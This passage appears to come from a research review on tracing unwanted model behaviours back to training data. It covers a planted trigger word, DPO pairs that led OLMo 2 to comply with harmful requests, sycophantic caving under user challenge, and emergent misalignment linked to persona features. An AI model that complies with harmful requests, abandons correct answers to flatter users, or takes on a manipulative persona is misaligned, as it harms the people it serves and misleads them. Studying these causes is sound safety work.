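| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

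Running only seed 1 would suggest that direction works and size doesn't, while seed 0 alone would suggest the opposite. Even with the same seed 1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 on a new sample of rollouts, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

The gradient of the trigger word alone, measured where the word occurred in real answers, did point in a consistent direction on all three seeds. In a long answer, the gradients of the many other words drown out this signal. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with planted facts and reduced it by averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

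The experiment covers one small model and one artificial word, but fluency and gradient size could also mislead an investigator in other settings. Checking whether ranking by either one does as well as the attribution scores takes little extra work.

### Preference data with a traceable cause

Preference training, which many developers use after supervised fine-tuning, gives the model pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer is marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

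$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the accepted answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from the difference between them.

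In a Goodfire study, Xiao and Aranguri traced an unplanned behavior in OLMo 2 7B to pairs in its DPO training data. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction. The researchers computed how the model's internal activations differed between its new, compliant answers and its old refusals. They then computed the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked highest the pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the behavior.

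Many of the top-ranked pairs were obviously connected to the behavior, because the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining lowered the rate of harmful answers by 63%. This was the largest reduction from any filtering method tested, including a gradient-based method, a language model that judged toxicity, and random removal. But when each method removed the fewest pairs, the gradient-based method and the judge did better.

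Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs lowered the rate by 78%. If effects were additive, swapping would lower the rate about twice as much as deleting the pairs, because it reverses their effect instead of only removing it. The actual drop was less than twice as large, partly because the rate can't fall by more than 100%.

Xiao and Aranguri also looked at which of twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. Dropping every pair that involved any of the four most suspect models lowered the rate of harmful answers by 84%. But different ranking methods produced different sets of four, so the result doesn't definitively show which models were responsible.

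### Sycophancy spread through preference data

The same method failed completely on a different behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" For OLMo 3 7B, the share of answers that changed to a wrong one rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

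Nothing in the training data looks like this behavior. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs come from conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and the accepted answer doesn't wrongly give in in any of them. A language model labeled 5.9% of accepted answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's view, so the pairs don't reward agreement in general either.

The cause was the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same answers but reversed the labels, the rate was 0.6%, well below the model's rate before training.

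They then trained 15 models on answers written by different pairs of models. The predictor $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variance in the trained models' sycophancy, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the accepted and rejected answers. Using a ratio makes sense because DPO rewards a ratio of probabilities. It also fits the finding that ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone produced less than half of the increase.

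Attributing the sycophancy to individual pairs did not work. Blank and colleagues used the method from the Goodfire study to remove up to 60,000 pairs, and sycophancy did not fall. They also tried scoring each pair by how much a system prompt describing the behavior shifts the model toward the accepted answer over the rejected one. With the settings of the original OLMo run, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs from the Qwen half made the model no more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000. With other settings, the difference was less than 3 points.

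Both methods could have failed because they rank the pairs badly, so their failure doesn't prove that sycophancy is spread across the whole dataset. Training on random subsets gives better evidence. About 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen half were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so over 70% of the dataset could be removed without reducing it. Even if all 60,000 filtered pairs had come from that half, 65,000 of its pairs would have remained. Filtering could have had a large effect only if a minority of pairs caused most of the sycophancy.

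Individual scores would be very hard to check in this case. If 75,000 pairs shared the 20-point increase equally, each would contribute less than 0.0003 points.

### Persona features and web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of emergent misalignment in pretraining. A common explanation is that fine-tuning on bad data strengthens a harmful character the model had already learned to imitate. The researchers used sparse autoencoders on four language models to find internal features that became more active after such fine-tuning. Some of these responded to jailbreak attempts, sarcasm or manipulation.

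Artificially raising a single feature in a well-behaved model could make it misaligned. Raising one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. This is good evidence that the feature affects behavior, but it doesn't show which training documents produced the feature.

To look for the source of each feature, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated it. Documents about villains, domination and manipulation ranked highest. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from a similar public collection. Vetter and colleagues describe the attribution as correlational, since a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Removing such documents and pretraining again would directly test whether they helped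 create the features, but the team could not afford to do so.

They instead fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. The human-written text didn't reliably cause misalignment, even when converted into questions and answers. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents at the same learning rate. Across models and learning rates, pairs based on the selected documents raised the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of 2.3.

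Both the content of the documents and the form in which it is presented during training matter. Each result comes from one seed, and the experiment adds text to a finished model instead of removing it from pretraining. It supports a connection between this kind of text and misalignment, but it can't show how much the original documents contributed.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

The cause of a disposition is concentrated if removing some small group of training data eliminates most of the behavior, and diffuse if no small group has much effect. In the Goodfire experiment, 8% of the pairs accounted for most of the harmful answers, so the cause was fairly concentrated. The cause of sycophancy in OLMo 3 was diffuse across pairs.

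Whether a cause is concentrated depends on what counts as one piece of data. OLMo's sycophancy came from tens of thousands of pairs, but largely from a single decision about which two models would write the answers. Emergent misalignment came entirely from one small dataset, but any of hundreds of different groups of examples in it could have produced the misalignment. An investigator who finds nothing at the level of examples should try larger units, such as whole datasets or the models that generated them. This also takes less compute, because removing each of 20 sources in turn requires only 20 retrained models per seed.

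Retraining without a small group of examples cannot distinguish a diffuse cause from irrelevant data, because the behavior does not change in either case. Removing a random fifth of the career advice has almost no effect, even though it is the whole cause. Before ruling out a source, researchers need to remove all of it, or train on it alone and see whether the behavior appears.

Some behaviors may have no specific source in the fine-tuning data. Epifano cites experiments on seven behaviors that OLMo 3 showed after supervised fine-tuning. For six of them, removing the 10% or 25% of documents that attribution ranked highest did no better than removing random documents. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning elicited these behaviors instead of teaching them, in which case almost any fine-tuning data that makes the model act as an assistant would bring them out. The same attribution methods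 did work on a mixture of ordinary conversations and risky financial advice, so the methods themselves weren't broken.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* proposes comparing two whole training pipelines, one that produces a model with the trait and one that doesn't. For two of three traits of a Gemini model, dropping a small set of prompts had almost no effect, but keeping the prompts and replacing their answers with another model's removed the trait. As with Epifano's corrections, the new answers may have counteracted the influence of other data, so the result is better evidence of how to remove the trait than of where it came from.

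### Whether the scores predicted an amount, a ranking or a direction

| Study | Intervention | Control | Seeds | Effect | What the scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Remove highest or lowest fifth of bad advice | Random fifth | 12 | 45% → 40% or almost 55% | A ranking of ten groups |
| Jaburi and colleagues | Remove top-ranked bad medical advice | Examples flagged by a classifier | – | Similar drop for both | A direction |
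| Epifano | Delete or correct a random quarter of bad advice | Unchanged data | 3 | −1.7 or −9.0 points | No scores used |
| Nautiyal | Remove rollouts with a bonus | Same number of random rollouts | 3 | −0.35, −0.15, −0.30; control 0 | Little beyond gradient size and fluency |
| Goodfire | Remove top 8% of preference pairs | Random pairs, judge, gradients | – | 63% fewer harmful answers | A direction |
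| Blank and colleagues | Remove up to 60,000 preference pairs | Unfiltered data | – | No reduction | Nothing for pairs |
| Vetter and colleagues | Add text based on top-ranked documents | Text based on random documents | 1 | 10.4% against 4.0% | A direction |

None of these studies used attribution scores to predict how many points a disposition would change by. Most of the methods produce scores in arbitrary units, which would first have to be calibrated on some retrained models. The regression on the sycophancy of the answer-writing models comes closest to predicting amounts, but it doesn't use attribution scores.

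Calibration would not be enough for the career-advice data, because the effects of removing examples aren't additive. If the 5,900 examples are divided into five random fifths, removing any one fifth hardly changes the misalignment rate. Additive scores that predict this must total close to zero for each fifth, and therefore for the whole dataset. But removing the whole dataset would lower the rate from 45% to under 5%, so no set of additive scores can predict both results.
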